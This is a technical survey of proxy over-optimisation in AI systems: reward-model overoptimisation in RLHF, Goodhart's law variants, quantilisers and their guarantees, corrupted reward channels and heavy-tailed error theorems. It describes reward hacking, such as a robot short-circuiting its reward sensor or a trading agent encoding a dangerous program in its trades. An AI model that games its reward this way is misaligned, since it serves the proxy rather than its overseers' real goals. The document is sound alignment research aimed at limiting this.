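# How much must be known about the true objective to limit over-optimisation of a proxy

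## The proxy, the true objective and the error between them

A proxy is a measurable stand-in for a goal, which is called the true objective. Over-optimisation occurs when a system keeps optimising the proxy past the point where doing so serves the true objective. Exam marks, for example, are a proxy for learning, and a teacher who drills only exam technique can raise marks while pupils learn less. Economists call this effect Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. Designers of AI systems use proxies because they know the true objective only in part or cannot practically measure it for every output. They therefore have to work out how much they must know about the true objective, and about the proxy's error, before they can optimise the proxy without doing harm.

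*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) shows over-optimisation in language models that summarise Reddit posts. Researchers asked people which of two summaries was better and trained a reward model, a network that predicts these choices and outputs a score. They then trained a second model to write summaries with high scores, with a penalty for straying from its original behaviour. By varying the penalty, they produced models optimised to different degrees, and they asked people to compare these models' summaries with the reference summaries in the dataset. Light optimisation improved the summaries. Under heavier optimisation, people liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually the score was anti-correlated with people's preferences.

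The case is old, but over-optimisation is still a problem. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats it as a core hazard of RLHF. The simulations in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) show that it diminishes only as repeated rounds of training bring the reward model closer to the true objective.

### Notation

Write V for the true objective, U for the proxy and X for the error, so that

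U = V + X.

A positive X means the proxy overrates the option. The summarisation model made this error on long summaries. When an editor improved a summary by shortening it, human evaluators preferred the edit 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model scored the edit higher only 62.6% of the time.

The equation requires U and V to be on a common scale but assumes nothing else, because X is whatever is left over. Reward-model scores have no natural zero, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, shifted every score so that the starting model averaged zero. The important assumptions are about how X behaves, and stating them requires a base distribution, π₀, which is the trusted behaviour from which optimisation starts. For the summaries, π₀ is the model before any training on the reward. An option drawn at random from π₀ has a value for each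 of U, V and X, so we can ask what their averages and variances are and whether they vary together.

### The normal case

Suppose that V and X are independent and normal, each with mean zero. The expected V for a given U then lies on a straight line through zero with slope cov(V, U) / var(U). Independence makes the covariance equal to var(V), and the variance of U is the sum of the two variances, so

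E[V | U = u] = u · var(V) / (var(V) + var(X)).

With equal variances the slope is one half, so an option that scores 4 has an expected true value of 2, and the other 2 is error. If the error has three times the variance of V, the expected true value drops to 1. Options selected for high U are therefore worth less, on average, than their scores. Selecting for high U still raises the expected true value, because the slope is positive however large the error.

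Gao and colleagues give this formula with general means, writing X for the true score and Z for the noise. They conclude that if independent normal noise were the only difference between the proxy and the true score, the true score would rise as long as the proxy rose. In their experiments, it rose and then fell. So the harm, unlike the disappointment, must come from error with a different distribution, error that depends on V, or a relationship between U and V that changes as selection proceeds.

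*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) had already described the disappointment in decision analysis. The reference entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes their example of three alternatives that each have a true value of zero, with estimates that have independent normal errors with standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, all of which is error. This is the case var(V) = 0 in the formula above. Smith and Winkler propose correcting the estimates by Bayesian adjustment, which in the normal case means multiplying each score by the slope.

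Shrinking every score by the same factor corrects expectations without changing the ranking, but knowing more about the error can change the ranking as well. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives an example in which the score is the true value V plus an error X, where V is normal with variance 1 and X is +10 or −10 with equal probability. An option with a score of 11 almost certainly has V = 1, while an option with a score of −8 almost certainly has V = 2. A designer who knows the distribution of the error would therefore choose the lower-scoring option, which is almost certainly better, without observing V for either.

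### Four mechanisms

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways the link between proxy and goal can fail. The basketball examples come from Garrabrant's earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, where height is a proxy for ability.

- Regressional: selection for the proxy also selects for noise, so a random seven-foot person is probably a worse player than the best player of six foot three.
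- Extremal: selection reaches a region where the old relationship no longer holds, as with the tallest man on record, who needed leg braces to walk.
- Causal: the designer's own intervention breaks the correlation, as when someone takes up basketball in order to grow taller.
- Adversarial: another agent with different goals exploits the proxy, as when hopeful players lie about their height.

The normal case is purely regressional, but a small change to it produces extremal error. Let the proxy U and the true value V be correlated normal variables, and suppose that only points within a large distance r of the origin are possible. If we draw many points and keep the one with the highest U, its V at first improves as the number of draws grows. With enough draws, however, the selected point lies close to the edge at U = r, where V = 0, so the true value returns to its average. This happens despite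 the correlation over ordinary points because that correlation doesn't determine which extreme points are possible.

Gao and colleagues attributed most of the decline in their curves to the extremal mechanism. For example, a reward model might learn from its training data that longer answers are better, and keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. They thought their models were too weak for adversarial behaviour and warned that their results might not carry over to stronger ones.

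### Three ways of applying pressure

The density ratio, w(y) = π(y) / π₀(y), is how many times as likely option y is under the optimised policy π as under π₀. If π₀ produces an option once in a thousand draws and π produces it once in ten, its density ratio is 100. Most of the theory uses one of three rules for changing these ratios.

A threshold keeps only options with U ≥ t and draws among them in proportion to π₀. If the options that pass make up a fraction q of the base distribution, each of them becomes 1/q times likelier and the others disappear. (A quantiliser, the subject of the next section, applies this rule with a fixed q.)

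Best-of-n draws n options from π₀ and keeps the one with the highest U. Without ties, an option that beats a fraction F of the base distribution has a density ratio of n·Fⁿ⁻¹. No option can become more than n times as likely as it was under π₀, because it has only n chances to appear.

Exponential tilting is the exact solution when the designer maximises average U minus β times the KL divergence from π₀, the penalty that is usual in language-model training. The solution is

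π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(U(y) / β),

and a smaller β means more pressure. If U has no upper limit, neither does the density ratio. In the normal case with both variances equal to 1, tilting raises the mean of V by 1/β at a cost of 1/β² in KL divergence. The first unit of divergence buys one unit of V, and the next unit of V costs three more.

### Measuring how far behaviour has moved

KL divergence is the average of log w under the optimised policy, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. For a threshold that keeps the top fraction q, it is log(1/q), so keeping the top 1% gives a KL divergence of 4.6 nats.

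Researchers have long calculated the KL divergence between best-of-n and the base model as log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 0.19 nats for n = 2 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. An OpenAI post on the mathematics of the method estimates that reaching 10 nats takes an n of about 60,000. The formula is exact only when ties are impossible. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved that it is in general an upper bound, and the gap can be wide. In their example, a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n can at most choose the better output every time, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact for long texts, where the same output seldom appears twice.

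KL divergence averages the logarithm of the density ratio w, so it gives little weight to a rare, enormous ratio. Two other measures give such ratios more weight. Chi-squared divergence is the average of w under π, minus 1. The Rényi divergence of order α is log(E[wᵅ]) / (α − 1), with the average taken under π₀. It approaches KL divergence as α approaches 1 and equals log(1 + chi-squared) at α = 2. As α grows without limit, it approaches the logarithm of the largest density ratio.

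A policy could sample from π₀ 99% of the time and otherwise produce one particular option that π₀ produces once in a million draws. That option would be about 10,000 times likelier than under π₀, yet the KL divergence would be only 0.08 nats, less than for best-of-2. The chi-squared divergence would be about 100 and the Rényi divergence of order 2 would be 4.6, roughly what they would be if the policy had discarded 99% of the base distribution. If the favoured option had a very large positive error, the KL divergence would be almost no help in detecting the problem.

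The three rules show the same contrast in the normal case. The values below follow from the definitions when V and X are independent and each have variance 1.

| Rule | Largest density ratio | KL (nats) | Chi-squared | Rényi, order 2 | Mean U | Mean V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold, top 1% | 100 | 4.6 | 99 | 4.6 | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| Best-of-100 | 100 | 3.6 | 49 | 3.9 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| Tilting, β = 1/2 | no limit | 4.0 | 2,980 | 8.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

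Tilting gains slightly more V than the other rules for a similar KL divergence by making a few extreme options thousands of times more likely. This is harmless when the error is normally distributed. With other error distributions, whether it does harm depends on what those extreme options are like.

KL divergence is also a poor measure for comparing training methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produced far more divergence than best-of-n for the same change in the true score. This may be partly because a policy can drift in ways unrelated to the reward, which adds divergence without changing U or V.

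### Heavy and light tails

The tail of a distribution describes how fast extreme values become rare. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, who also write U = X + V, use the standard definition: X is heavy-tailed if

exp(t·x) · P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every t > 0,

which means that the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential. Otherwise X is light-tailed.

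Suppose an error is known to exceed 10. The probability that it also exceeds 20 depends on the tail of its distribution. If P(X > x) = 1/x² for x above 1, which is a heavy tail, the probability is one in four. If P(X > x) = e⁻ˣ, which counts as light, it is about one in 22,000. For a standard normal error, it is less than one in 10⁶⁵. A huge error is therefore always a plausible explanation for a huge score when the error has a heavy tail.

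In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimisation is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the tail of the error distribution determines which form applies. A language model with a limited context has finitely many possible outputs, so its error has a maximum and cannot, strictly speaking, be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues therefore call an error effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over that range.

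### Five kinds of information about the true objective

Knowing only the proxy U is not enough to limit over-optimisation, because any set of proxy scores is compatible with any true objective V if the error X can take whatever values make up the difference. The known guarantees also rely on one or more of the following.

- **A bound on average error under a trusted distribution.** The designer knows that options from π₀ have an average error of at most c, but not which options carry it. A cap on the density ratio then limits how much of that error selection can concentrate.
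- **The class of the error's tail.** The designer knows whether X is heavy-tailed or light-tailed. The favourable theorems of Kwa and colleagues also require X to be independent of V, and they concede that this seems to fail in practice. The taste for long summaries is the sort of error that makes independence doubtful, because length also affects how much of a post a summary covers.
- **A correlation or an angle.** The designer knows how closely U and V move together. In the normal case with equal variances the correlation is 0.71, and if one treats U and V as vectors, with the correlation as the cosine of the angle between them, the angle is 45 degrees. A correlation over ordinary options may be worth little at the extremes, as the example with the boundary at distance r shows.
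- **A number of bits.** One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question with even odds. Here the quantity of interest is how much someone must tell the optimiser about V before it can safely optimise at all.
- **A sample of true judgements.** The designer can have V assessed for a limited number of options and use the results to train the proxy or to check it. Small samples may buy almost nothing: in the experiments of Gao and colleagues, where a large reward model supplied the judgements, proxies of every size stayed close to chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

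## Quantilisers: guarantees from a bound on average error

To use a bound on average error under π₀, a designer needs a selection method that caps the density ratio. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) described such a method in a 2016 workshop paper and called it a quantiliser. One of her examples is an agent whose task is to win money on the stock market, without regard for whether it causes a crash. MIRI's *New paper*, a summary of her work, presents quantilising as a formal version of satisficing, or settling for an option that is good enough.

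A q-quantiliser is a threshold rule with q fixed in advance. It ranks options by U, gives each option y in the top fraction q of the base distribution π₀ a probability of π₀(y)/q, and gives the others none. An option that straddles the cut-off gets the remaining probability. With ten equally likely options and q = 0.25, for instance, the top two have probability 0.4 each and the third has 0.2, so no option is more than four times as likely as under π₀. At q = 1 the quantiliser imitates π₀, and as q approaches zero it approaches a maximiser that can choose only options with positive probability under π₀. For the trading agent, π₀ could be the plans a human trader might make, weighted by how likely the trader is to make them.

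### The guarantee and its proof

Let cost(y) be any harm that U leaves out. It must never be negative, and its average under π₀ must be at most c. Since π(y) ≤ π₀(y)/q for every option,

E_π[cost] = Σ π(y) · cost(y) ≤ (1/q) · Σ π₀(y) · cost(y) ≤ c/q.

In the notation U = V + X, the relevant cost is the amount by which the proxy overrates an option, max(X, 0). V is never less than U minus this amount, so

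E_π[V] ≥ E_π[U] − c/q.

If c = 0.001 and q = 0.01, the average cost under the quantiliser is at most 0.1. If a cost of 1 stands for a market crash and nothing else has a cost, one human plan in a thousand causes a crash, and at worst one quantiliser plan in ten does. The worst case occurs when every crash-causing plan is profitable enough to rank in the top 1%.

Estimating c can take thousands of samples. If one in a thousand plans from π₀ causes a crash, a designer who samples 1,000 plans will see no crash 37% of the time. The designer needs about 3,000 samples without a crash to conclude with 95% confidence that the crash rate is below one in a thousand. This limits only how often crashes happen. To limit the average cost, the designer must also know how bad a single plan could be.

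The guarantee also addresses a standard worry about satisficing, which is that an agent that only has to reach a target may build a maximiser, because a maximiser would be very good at reaching it. A quantiliser could also build one, but at most 1/q times as often as π₀ does, and a human trader would hardly ever build one.

### No other rule scores higher with the same guarantee

If a policy π never makes the average cost more than 1/q times its value under π₀, whatever the cost function, then the density ratio π(y)/π₀(y) can't exceed 1/q for any option y. For any option y*, consider the cost function that equals 1/π₀(y*) at y* and zero elsewhere. Its average is 1 under π₀ and π(y*)/π₀(y*) under π, so a ratio above 1/q would violate the guarantee.

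Among the policies that obey the cap, the one with the highest average U gives the top-ranked option as much probability as the cap allows, then the next, and so on until no probability is left. This policy is the quantiliser. It follows that no policy with the same worst-case guarantee has a higher average U, which is Taylor's optimality theorem.

Best-of-100 and the 0.01-quantiliser both cap the density ratio at 100, but best-of-100 has a lower average U because it gives the full factor of 100 only to the very top of the ranking and puts some probability on options below the top 1%. Exponential tilting guarantees no such cap when U is unbounded. But if all scores lie within a range R, its density ratio can't exceed exp(R/β), which is about 148 for R = 5 and β = 1.

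### Choosing q

Taylor's original argument lets the designer choose q. Her second reading, listed under January 2016 in LessWrong's *Quantilization* index, derives q from the quality of the proxy. Suppose the designer knows that |U − V| averages at most k under π₀. The agent then picks the policy with the highest average V when an adversary chooses the worst V that fits this bound. The agent may also do nothing, which is worth zero.

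The adversary gains nothing by making V higher than U anywhere, so the true utility is U minus a non-negative cost with an average of at most k. The most damaging choice is to put all of the cost where the density ratio is highest. The agent therefore maximises

E_π[U] − k · (largest density ratio).

For any given largest ratio, a quantiliser has the highest average U, so the solution is a quantiliser. The agent acts only if its guaranteed value is positive.

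As selection gets harder, the guarantee first rises and then falls. Suppose U is normal under π₀ with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and k = 0.001. Selecting the top 1% guarantees an average V of 2.57. The guarantee peaks at 2.72, when the agent selects about the top 0.33%, and drops to 2.37 at the top 0.1%. At the top 0.01% it is about −6, although the average U has risen to almost 4. With a poorer proxy, k = 0.1, the best choice is to select about the top 18%, and the guarantee is only 0.9.

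At the best q, the guaranteed value equals the score at the cut-off, because adding an option raises the guarantee only if the option scores above the current guarantee. A designer can therefore find q from k and the distribution of scores, both of which come from π₀.

### Stronger assumptions about the error

The factor 1/q allows for an error concentrated on exactly the options that the quantiliser selects. If the designer also knows that very large errors are rare, the bound grows more slowly. Suppose |X|ᵖ has an average of at most Mᵖ under π₀, for some p ≥ 1. Hölder's inequality then gives

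E_π[|X|] ≤ M · (1/q)^(1/p).

For a quantiliser, Taylor's guarantee with |X|ᵖ as the cost shows that the average of |X|ᵖ under π is at most Mᵖ/q. The average of |X| is at most the p-th root of the average of |X|ᵖ, so it is at most M/q^(1/p), which gives the bound.

An error is sub-Gaussian with scale σ if E[exp(tX)] ≤ exp(t²σ²/2) for every t, which means roughly that its tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. Treating exp(tX) as the cost and taking logarithms gives E_π[X] ≤ log(1/q)/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. The best choice of t turns this into

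E_π[X] ≤ σ · √(2 log(1/q)).

The table sets M or σ to 1.

| Known about the error under π₀ | Bound on average error | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 | q = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First moment (p = 1) | 1/q | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Second moment (p = 2) | (1/q)^(1/2) | 3.2 | 10 | 32 |
| Fourth moment (p = 4) | (1/q)^(1/4) | 1.8 | 3.2 | 5.6 |
| Sub-Gaussian | √(2 log(1/q)) | 2.1 | 3.0 | 3.7 |

The scales σ and M are not quite comparable. A standard normal error has σ = 1 but a fourth-moment scale M of 1.3, so its fourth-moment bound at q = 0.01 is 4.2 rather than the 3.2 that M = 1 would give. The sub-Gaussian bound of 3.0 is fairly tight for this error. The average error in the top 1% by U would be 2.7 if these were also the top 1% by X, and it is 1.9 if V and X are independent with equal variance.

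Unlike the favourable theorems of Kwa and colleagues, these bounds do not require X to be independent of V. However, they limit only the error. Whether V keeps rising as q shrinks depends on how the tails of V and X compare, which is the subject of the tail theorems.

Higher moments are also harder to verify. An error of 100 that occurs once in a million draws adds only 0.0001 to the average error and 0.01 to the average square, but it adds 100 to the average fourth power. A designer who had never seen this error could easily believe that M was 1 for p = 4 when it was at least 3.2. If that were the only error, the first-moment bound at q = 0.01 would be 0.01 and the fourth-moment bound would be 10. So a stronger assumption doesn't always give a smaller bound, and a designer who can defend several assumptions should use the one that gives the smallest.

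### Corrupt rewards

Taylor's guarantee takes the bound on average error as given. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) studied what an agent can achieve when some of the rewards it learns from are wrong. Their agent moves between a finite number of states. Each state has a true reward V between 0 and 1, and a corruption function turns this into the reward U that the agent observes. A house robot, for example, might discover that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so that U = 1 where V is close to 0. They measured failure by regret, which is how much less true reward the agent collects than an optimal agent that knows the environment.

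Without some limit on the corruption, no agent can be guaranteed to do well. If every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, the worst-case regret of any agent is at least half of the highest worst-case regret that any agent could have. The proof of this no-free-lunch theorem pairs each world with a mirror image. A state worth V in the first world is worth 1 − V in the second, where a different corruption function produces the same observed U. The agent sees the same rewards in both worlds, so it behaves the same way, and its true rewards in the two add up to 1 per step. An agent that earns 0.9 per step in one world therefore earns 0.1 in the other. A robot that avoids the shower and bakes cakes instead is no safer, because the reward for cakes could be the corrupt one.

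Everitt and colleagues therefore assume that at most m of the N states are corrupt. They chose this over assuming that the error is small everywhere because, in all their examples, the few errors are very large. They also assume an easy environment, in which the agent can reach any state and stay there, and for every δ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction δ of the states have a true reward below δ. For instance, at least half of the states have a true reward of 0.5 or more.

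Maximising can fail almost completely even under these assumptions. In the worst case, an agent that maximises observed reward has an average regret of 1 − 1/N per step, or 0.99 with 100 states that might be corrupt. An agent that treats U only as evidence about V and maximises expected true reward can do just as badly. After exploring, it settles on the state that seems best given its prior beliefs. But that state could have the lowest true reward, and the state that looked worst could have the highest. This requires only two corrupt states, and the agent can't detect it because its observations would be the same either way.

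A quantiliser does much better. It visits every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. At worst, all m corrupt states are among the candidates and are worth nothing, while the others are worth at least δ. At least (1 − δ)N states qualify, so the average true reward is at least

δ · (1 − m / ((1 − δ)N)).

This is highest at δ = 1 − √(m/N), which gives

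average regret ≤ 1 − (1 − √(m/N))².

If 0.1% of the states are corrupt, δ is 0.968, at least 3.2% of the states qualify, and at most one in 32 of those is corrupt. The regret is at most about 0.06. Taylor's bound gives almost the same result. With a uniform base distribution over states, the average error is at most 0.001, and quantilising at q = 0.032 raises it to at most 0.032. Subtracting this from an observed reward of at least 0.968 leaves a true reward of at least 0.937, compared with 0.938 from the theorem.

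This protection comes from a base distribution in which corrupt options are rare, not from randomness alone. Suppose one action leads to a sound state worth almost 1, and many other actions all lead to the same corrupt state, which appears to be worth 1 but is worth nothing. An agent that randomises over actions, as the common softmax and ε-greedy rules do, will spend nearly all its time in the corrupt state. A quantiliser that randomises over states picks each of the two with probability one half, because the corrupt state counts only once however many actions lead to it.

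The result weakens when the agent can't stay in one place. Everitt and colleagues extend the quantiliser to choose among policies that collect their rewards from separate sets of states. It favours policies with larger sets because corruption is less likely to affect all of a large set. But the bound guarantees little if the agent spends most of its time travelling between rewarding states. Everitt and colleagues describe this version as unsuitable for practical use because it must evaluate every stationary policy.

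They also tested the simple quantiliser in a grid of 25 tiles, with one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9, one corrupt tile that appeared to be worth 1 but was worth 0, and empty tiles worth 0.1. Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of each action, got stuck on the corrupt tile and earned a true reward of about 0.01 with four goals. Quantilisers with thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 earned between 0.67 and 0.77, close to the 0.72 expected from an even choice among the four goals and the corrupt tile. With only one goal, an even choice would earn 0.45, but the quantilisers earned between 0.05 and 0.38. Individual runs varied widely, since an agent that chooses the corrupt tile stays there. The grid doesn't satisfy the theorem's assumption about rewards, because most tiles are worth only 0.1, so these results illustrate the idea but don't test the bound.

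Better information can remove the need to randomise. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent sees the reward for a state only while it is in that state, so it has no other observation to check an inflated reward against. If it can also observe that reward from other states, it can compare the observations. Everitt and colleagues prove that the agent can learn every true reward if it can observe each state either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2m states, in which case the majority of observations must be correct. For example, a robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful. The proof assumes that the corruption depends on where the agent is when it observes. Asking people would not help if they all shared the same mistaken view.

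### When the base distribution is unsafe

All of these bounds are multiples of the risk already present in π₀. If 5% of the trader's plans cause a crash, the bound at q = 0.01 is a cost of 5, which is useless when the worst possible cost is 1. MIRI acknowledges that quantilisers depend strongly on the choice of base distribution and behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

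This could be true of many human actions. Small choices have large and unpredictable consequences, and a decision to leave home five minutes late might lead to great harm or great good. For a human these possibilities roughly cancel out. An optimiser that can predict the consequences might keep the harmful actions and lose the beneficial ones, and it would still satisfy the cost bound because the average harm under π₀ was already large.

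The usual reply is to base π₀ on people doing the task carefully in a narrow domain, where a single action can do only limited damage. Taylor also suggests restricting the guarantee to a domain in which the agent should have little impact, while letting the agent have a large impact elsewhere. A designer who still distrusts π₀ can raise q towards 1, but at q = 1 the agent only imitates π₀, with whatever risk that carries.

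A learned imitator may also differ from the people it copies. If people never take a certain disastrous action but the model gives it a probability of one in ten thousand, a 0.01-quantiliser might take it one time in a hundred. The bound on average cost therefore has to hold for the distribution the agent uses.

### Long sequences of choices

An agent that quantilises each of n successive choices separately can make a particular sequence of choices up to (1/q)ⁿ times as likely as it was under π₀. For ten choices, this factor is 10²⁰ at q = 0.01 and still about 1,000 at q = 0.5.

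Small departures from π₀ can add up to a sequence of actions that π₀ would almost never produce. For example, a program might buy or sell one share every minute, with each equally likely under π₀. Another computer records the trades as ones and zeros and, after a million trades, runs the resulting file as software. The trades could encode a dangerous program even though no single trade is more than twice as likely as under π₀.

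Quantilising the whole plan at once restores the factor of 1/q, but leaves less room for selection at each step. Suppose an agent picks two numbers between 0 and 1, wants their sum to be large, and has a uniform base distribution. If it samples from the top eighth for each number separately, the average sum is 1.875 and the largest density ratio is 64. If it samples from the top eighth of all pairs, the ratio falls to 8 and the average sum to 1.67. The loss is greater over longer sequences. A total factor of 100 spread evenly over ten choices leaves a factor of 1.58 for each, which means keeping the top 63% every time.

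Quantilising each choice separately is safe if the total cost is the sum of the costs of the choices and no choice affects the cost of another. Each expected cost then grows by a factor of at most 1/q, and so does their sum. Vanessa Kosoy extended this case to sequential decisions in *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*. A Markov decision process, or MDP, is a model in which each action leads from one state to the next with known probabilities. The unknown cost becomes an unknown penalty in the reward function, and the quantilal policy maximises the known reward while limiting the worst penalty consistent with what the designer knows about the reference behaviour.

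If the penalty depends only on the current state and action, its total depends only on how often the agent visits each state-action pair, which is called the policy's occupancy measure. The designer therefore has to cap the ratio between occupancy measures, and can ignore the probabilities of exact sequences. Kosoy showed that the quantilal policy needs no memory of earlier states, and that if future rewards are discounted by a fixed proportion at each step, the rule for each state need not change over time. An algorithm can approximate the policy in polynomial time. Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, then proved that an exact solution can also be found in polynomial time.

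This makes the share trader safe only if the description of the state includes everything the harm depends on. If the state includes the contents of the recorded file, the bound covers a penalty on the dangerous file. But a file of a million bits has 2^1,000,000 possible contents, which is too many even for an algorithm that is efficient in the number of states. If the designer leaves the file out, the model is manageable, but the guarantee doesn't cover harm from the file.

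### Errors in both directions

So far the error X has never been negative. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) lets the proxy underrate options too, which makes X negative. The paper splits the true reward into an explicit part, U, and a hidden part, which is −X in the notation used here. The demonstrations, which play the role of π₀, are adequate if X averages at most k under them. The idea is that a teacher who leaves something out of the instructions should demonstrate it. Which policy has the best guarantee depends on how far the proxy can overrate or underrate an option.

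**The proxy never underrates an option by more than c.** Quantilising has the best guarantee, which is

E_π[V] ≥ E_π[U] − k/q − c(1 − q)/q.

With c = 0, this is Taylor's result. The extra term can be large. For k = 0.001 and q = 0.01, allowing the proxy to underrate options by up to 0.001 raises the possible loss from 0.1 to about 0.2, and allowing up to 1 raises it to 99.1.

If the proxy never overrates an option by more than c but may underrate options without limit, quantilising is the wrong choice. Maximising U guarantees at least the highest score minus c, and imitation guarantees the average score under π₀ minus k. No policy can guarantee more than the better of these. If the highest score is 10, the average is 4, c = 2 and k = 1, maximising guarantees 8 and imitation guarantees 3. A quantiliser discards some options, and an adversary can make the proxy underrate one of those so much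 that it offsets an overrating of c on every option the quantiliser keeps. The quantiliser then risks the same loss of c as a maximiser, but from a lower score.

If the error is unbounded in both directions, only exact imitation of π₀ has a guarantee. Any other policy chooses some option more often than π₀ does and another less often. An adversary can overrate the first and underrate the second by amounts that leave the average error under π₀ unchanged but make the new policy's expected loss arbitrarily large.

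Carey's result depends on k bounding the net error, in which overrating and underrating can cancel. Suppose the error X is +1,000 or −1,000 with equal probability. The net error is zero, but the average overrating, max(X, 0), is 500. A designer who can bound the average overrating separately can use a quantiliser whether or not the proxy also underrates some options, because underrating only makes V higher than the guarantee requires. Such a bound is difficult to justify, though less so for a well-defined task, where people can recognise most of the bad outcomes, than for an agent with open-ended influence on the world. Even where the theory favours quantilising, the practical benefit may be small. In Carey's experiments, quantilisers beat maximisers throughout but substantially beat plain imitation in only one of three environments.

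### The bit-limit objection

Some critics argue that a quantiliser performs about as well as a maximiser whose output is limited to log₂(1/q) bits, plus a constant. For q = 0.01, log₂(1/q) is about 6.6 bits. They conclude that quantilising is no better than controlling AI by restricting its output, which safety researchers had already considered and found unsatisfactory.

One half of the argument starts with a long list of random draws from π₀. About one draw in 1/q is in the top fraction q, so one probably appears within the first few multiples of 1/q draws, and a maximiser can specify its position in the list with only about log₂(1/q) bits. The other half compares a quantiliser with a maximiser that picks the best strategy describable in n bits. If π₀ favours strategies with short descriptions, the best n-bit strategy has a probability of roughly 2⁻ⁿ, and a quantiliser with q slightly below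 2⁻ⁿ will do at least as well as the maximiser.

The equivalence concerns how high the two agents score and implies much less about their safety. A maximiser that picks the best of 1/q fresh draws from π₀ is using best-of-n, which has a density ratio of at most 1/q, so the same guarantee on cost applies. The limit on bits helps here because the options come from π₀. With two bits, the agent can choose the best of four options. If π₀ describes human behaviour, these are things a person might have done, but if π₀ is a distribution over short computer programs, they are programs that no one has checked, and the average cost under π₀ may be unknown or very high.

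The objection is stronger when it concerns what a quantiliser can achieve. Suppose a task needs a plan so good that a human would produce one only once in a billion attempts. The agent then needs q = 10⁻⁹, or about 30 bits of selection, and the guarantee only limits the expected cost to a billion times the average cost of an ordinary human plan. To guarantee an expected cost below 0.1, the designer would have to know that this average is below 10⁻¹⁰, and no feasible number of test samples could establish that.

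## Tail theorems: when extreme errors defeat selection and KL penalties

The bounds for quantilisers don't determine what happens to V as selection gets stronger without limit. If the error has a heavy tail, the highest scores come almost entirely from error and the gain in V disappears. If the error has a light enough tail and is independent of V, V keeps rising.

### Selecting above a threshold

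Kwa and colleagues prove two theorems about the average of V among options with U ≥ t, as t grows. Both assume that X and V are independent and that V has a finite mean.

**Heavy-tailed error.** X must be subexponential, which means that the sum of two independent draws exceeds a very high level about twice as often as a single draw does. A very large sum then almost always comes from one very large draw. Power laws and log-normal distributions both qualify. The tail of V must also be lighter than the tail of X by more than a linear factor: for some p > 1, tᵖ · P(V > t) / P(X > t) goes to zero. Under these conditions

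E[V | U ≥ t] → E[V],

so extreme selection does no better than drawing from π₀. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

Suppose the error X is light-tailed in the sense that P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) goes to zero as t grows, as it does for a normal error. If V also has no upper bound, then E[V | U ≥ t] grows without limit.

Suppose V is standard normal and the error follows the power law P(X > x) = (1 + x)⁻³ for x ≥ 0. This error has mean 0.5 and variance 0.75. For comparison, take a normal error with the same mean and variance, so that both proxies have a correlation of 0.76 with V.

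| Threshold t | Normal error: share passing | Normal error: mean V | Power-law error: share passing | Power-law error: mean V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 0.80 | 30% | 0.99 |
| 2 | 13% | 1.23 | 9.5% | 1.28 |
| 3 | 2.9% | 1.72 | 2.8% | 1.11 |
| 4 | 0.41% | 2.23 | 1.1% | 0.77 |
| 6 | 0.0016% | 3.31 | 0.33% | 0.47 |
| 10 | 3 × 10⁻¹³ | 5.53 | 0.079% | 0.28 |
| 20 | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁹ | 11.2 | 0.011% | 0.14 |

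Under light selection, the power-law proxy does slightly better than the normal one. Its mean V peaks at about 1.3 near t = 2 and then falls towards zero. The contrast between the proxies also holds when we compare equal shares instead of equal thresholds. Among the top 0.1% by score, the mean V is 2.5 with the normal error and 0.3 with the power-law error.

The difference comes from the most likely way to reach a high score. With the power-law error, an option with V = 0 needs an error above 20 to pass a threshold of 20, and one option in 9,261 has such an error. An option with V = 2 needs an error above only 18, which is only 1.35 times as likely. Only about 2% of options have a V of 2 or more, so their small advantage hardly changes the mix of options that pass. With the normal error, an error above 18 is more than 10²¹ times as likely as one above 20, so nearly all the options that pass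 have a large V as well as a large error.

The proofs use the ratio P(X > t − v) / P(X > t), which measures how much selection favours an option with V = v over one with V = 0. For a subexponential error, this ratio approaches 1 for every fixed v as t grows, so the distribution of V returns to what it was under π₀. Most of the proof is spent showing that rare, very large values of V do not change this result, which requires the condition on the tail of V. For the light-tailed error, selection favours an option with V = c + 1 over one with V = c by a factor that grows without limit. Options with V below c therefore become negligible beside those with V above c + 1, for every c.

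When V is standard normal, integration by parts gives an exact formula for any independent error with a density:

E[V | U ≥ t] = (density of U at t) / P(U ≥ t).

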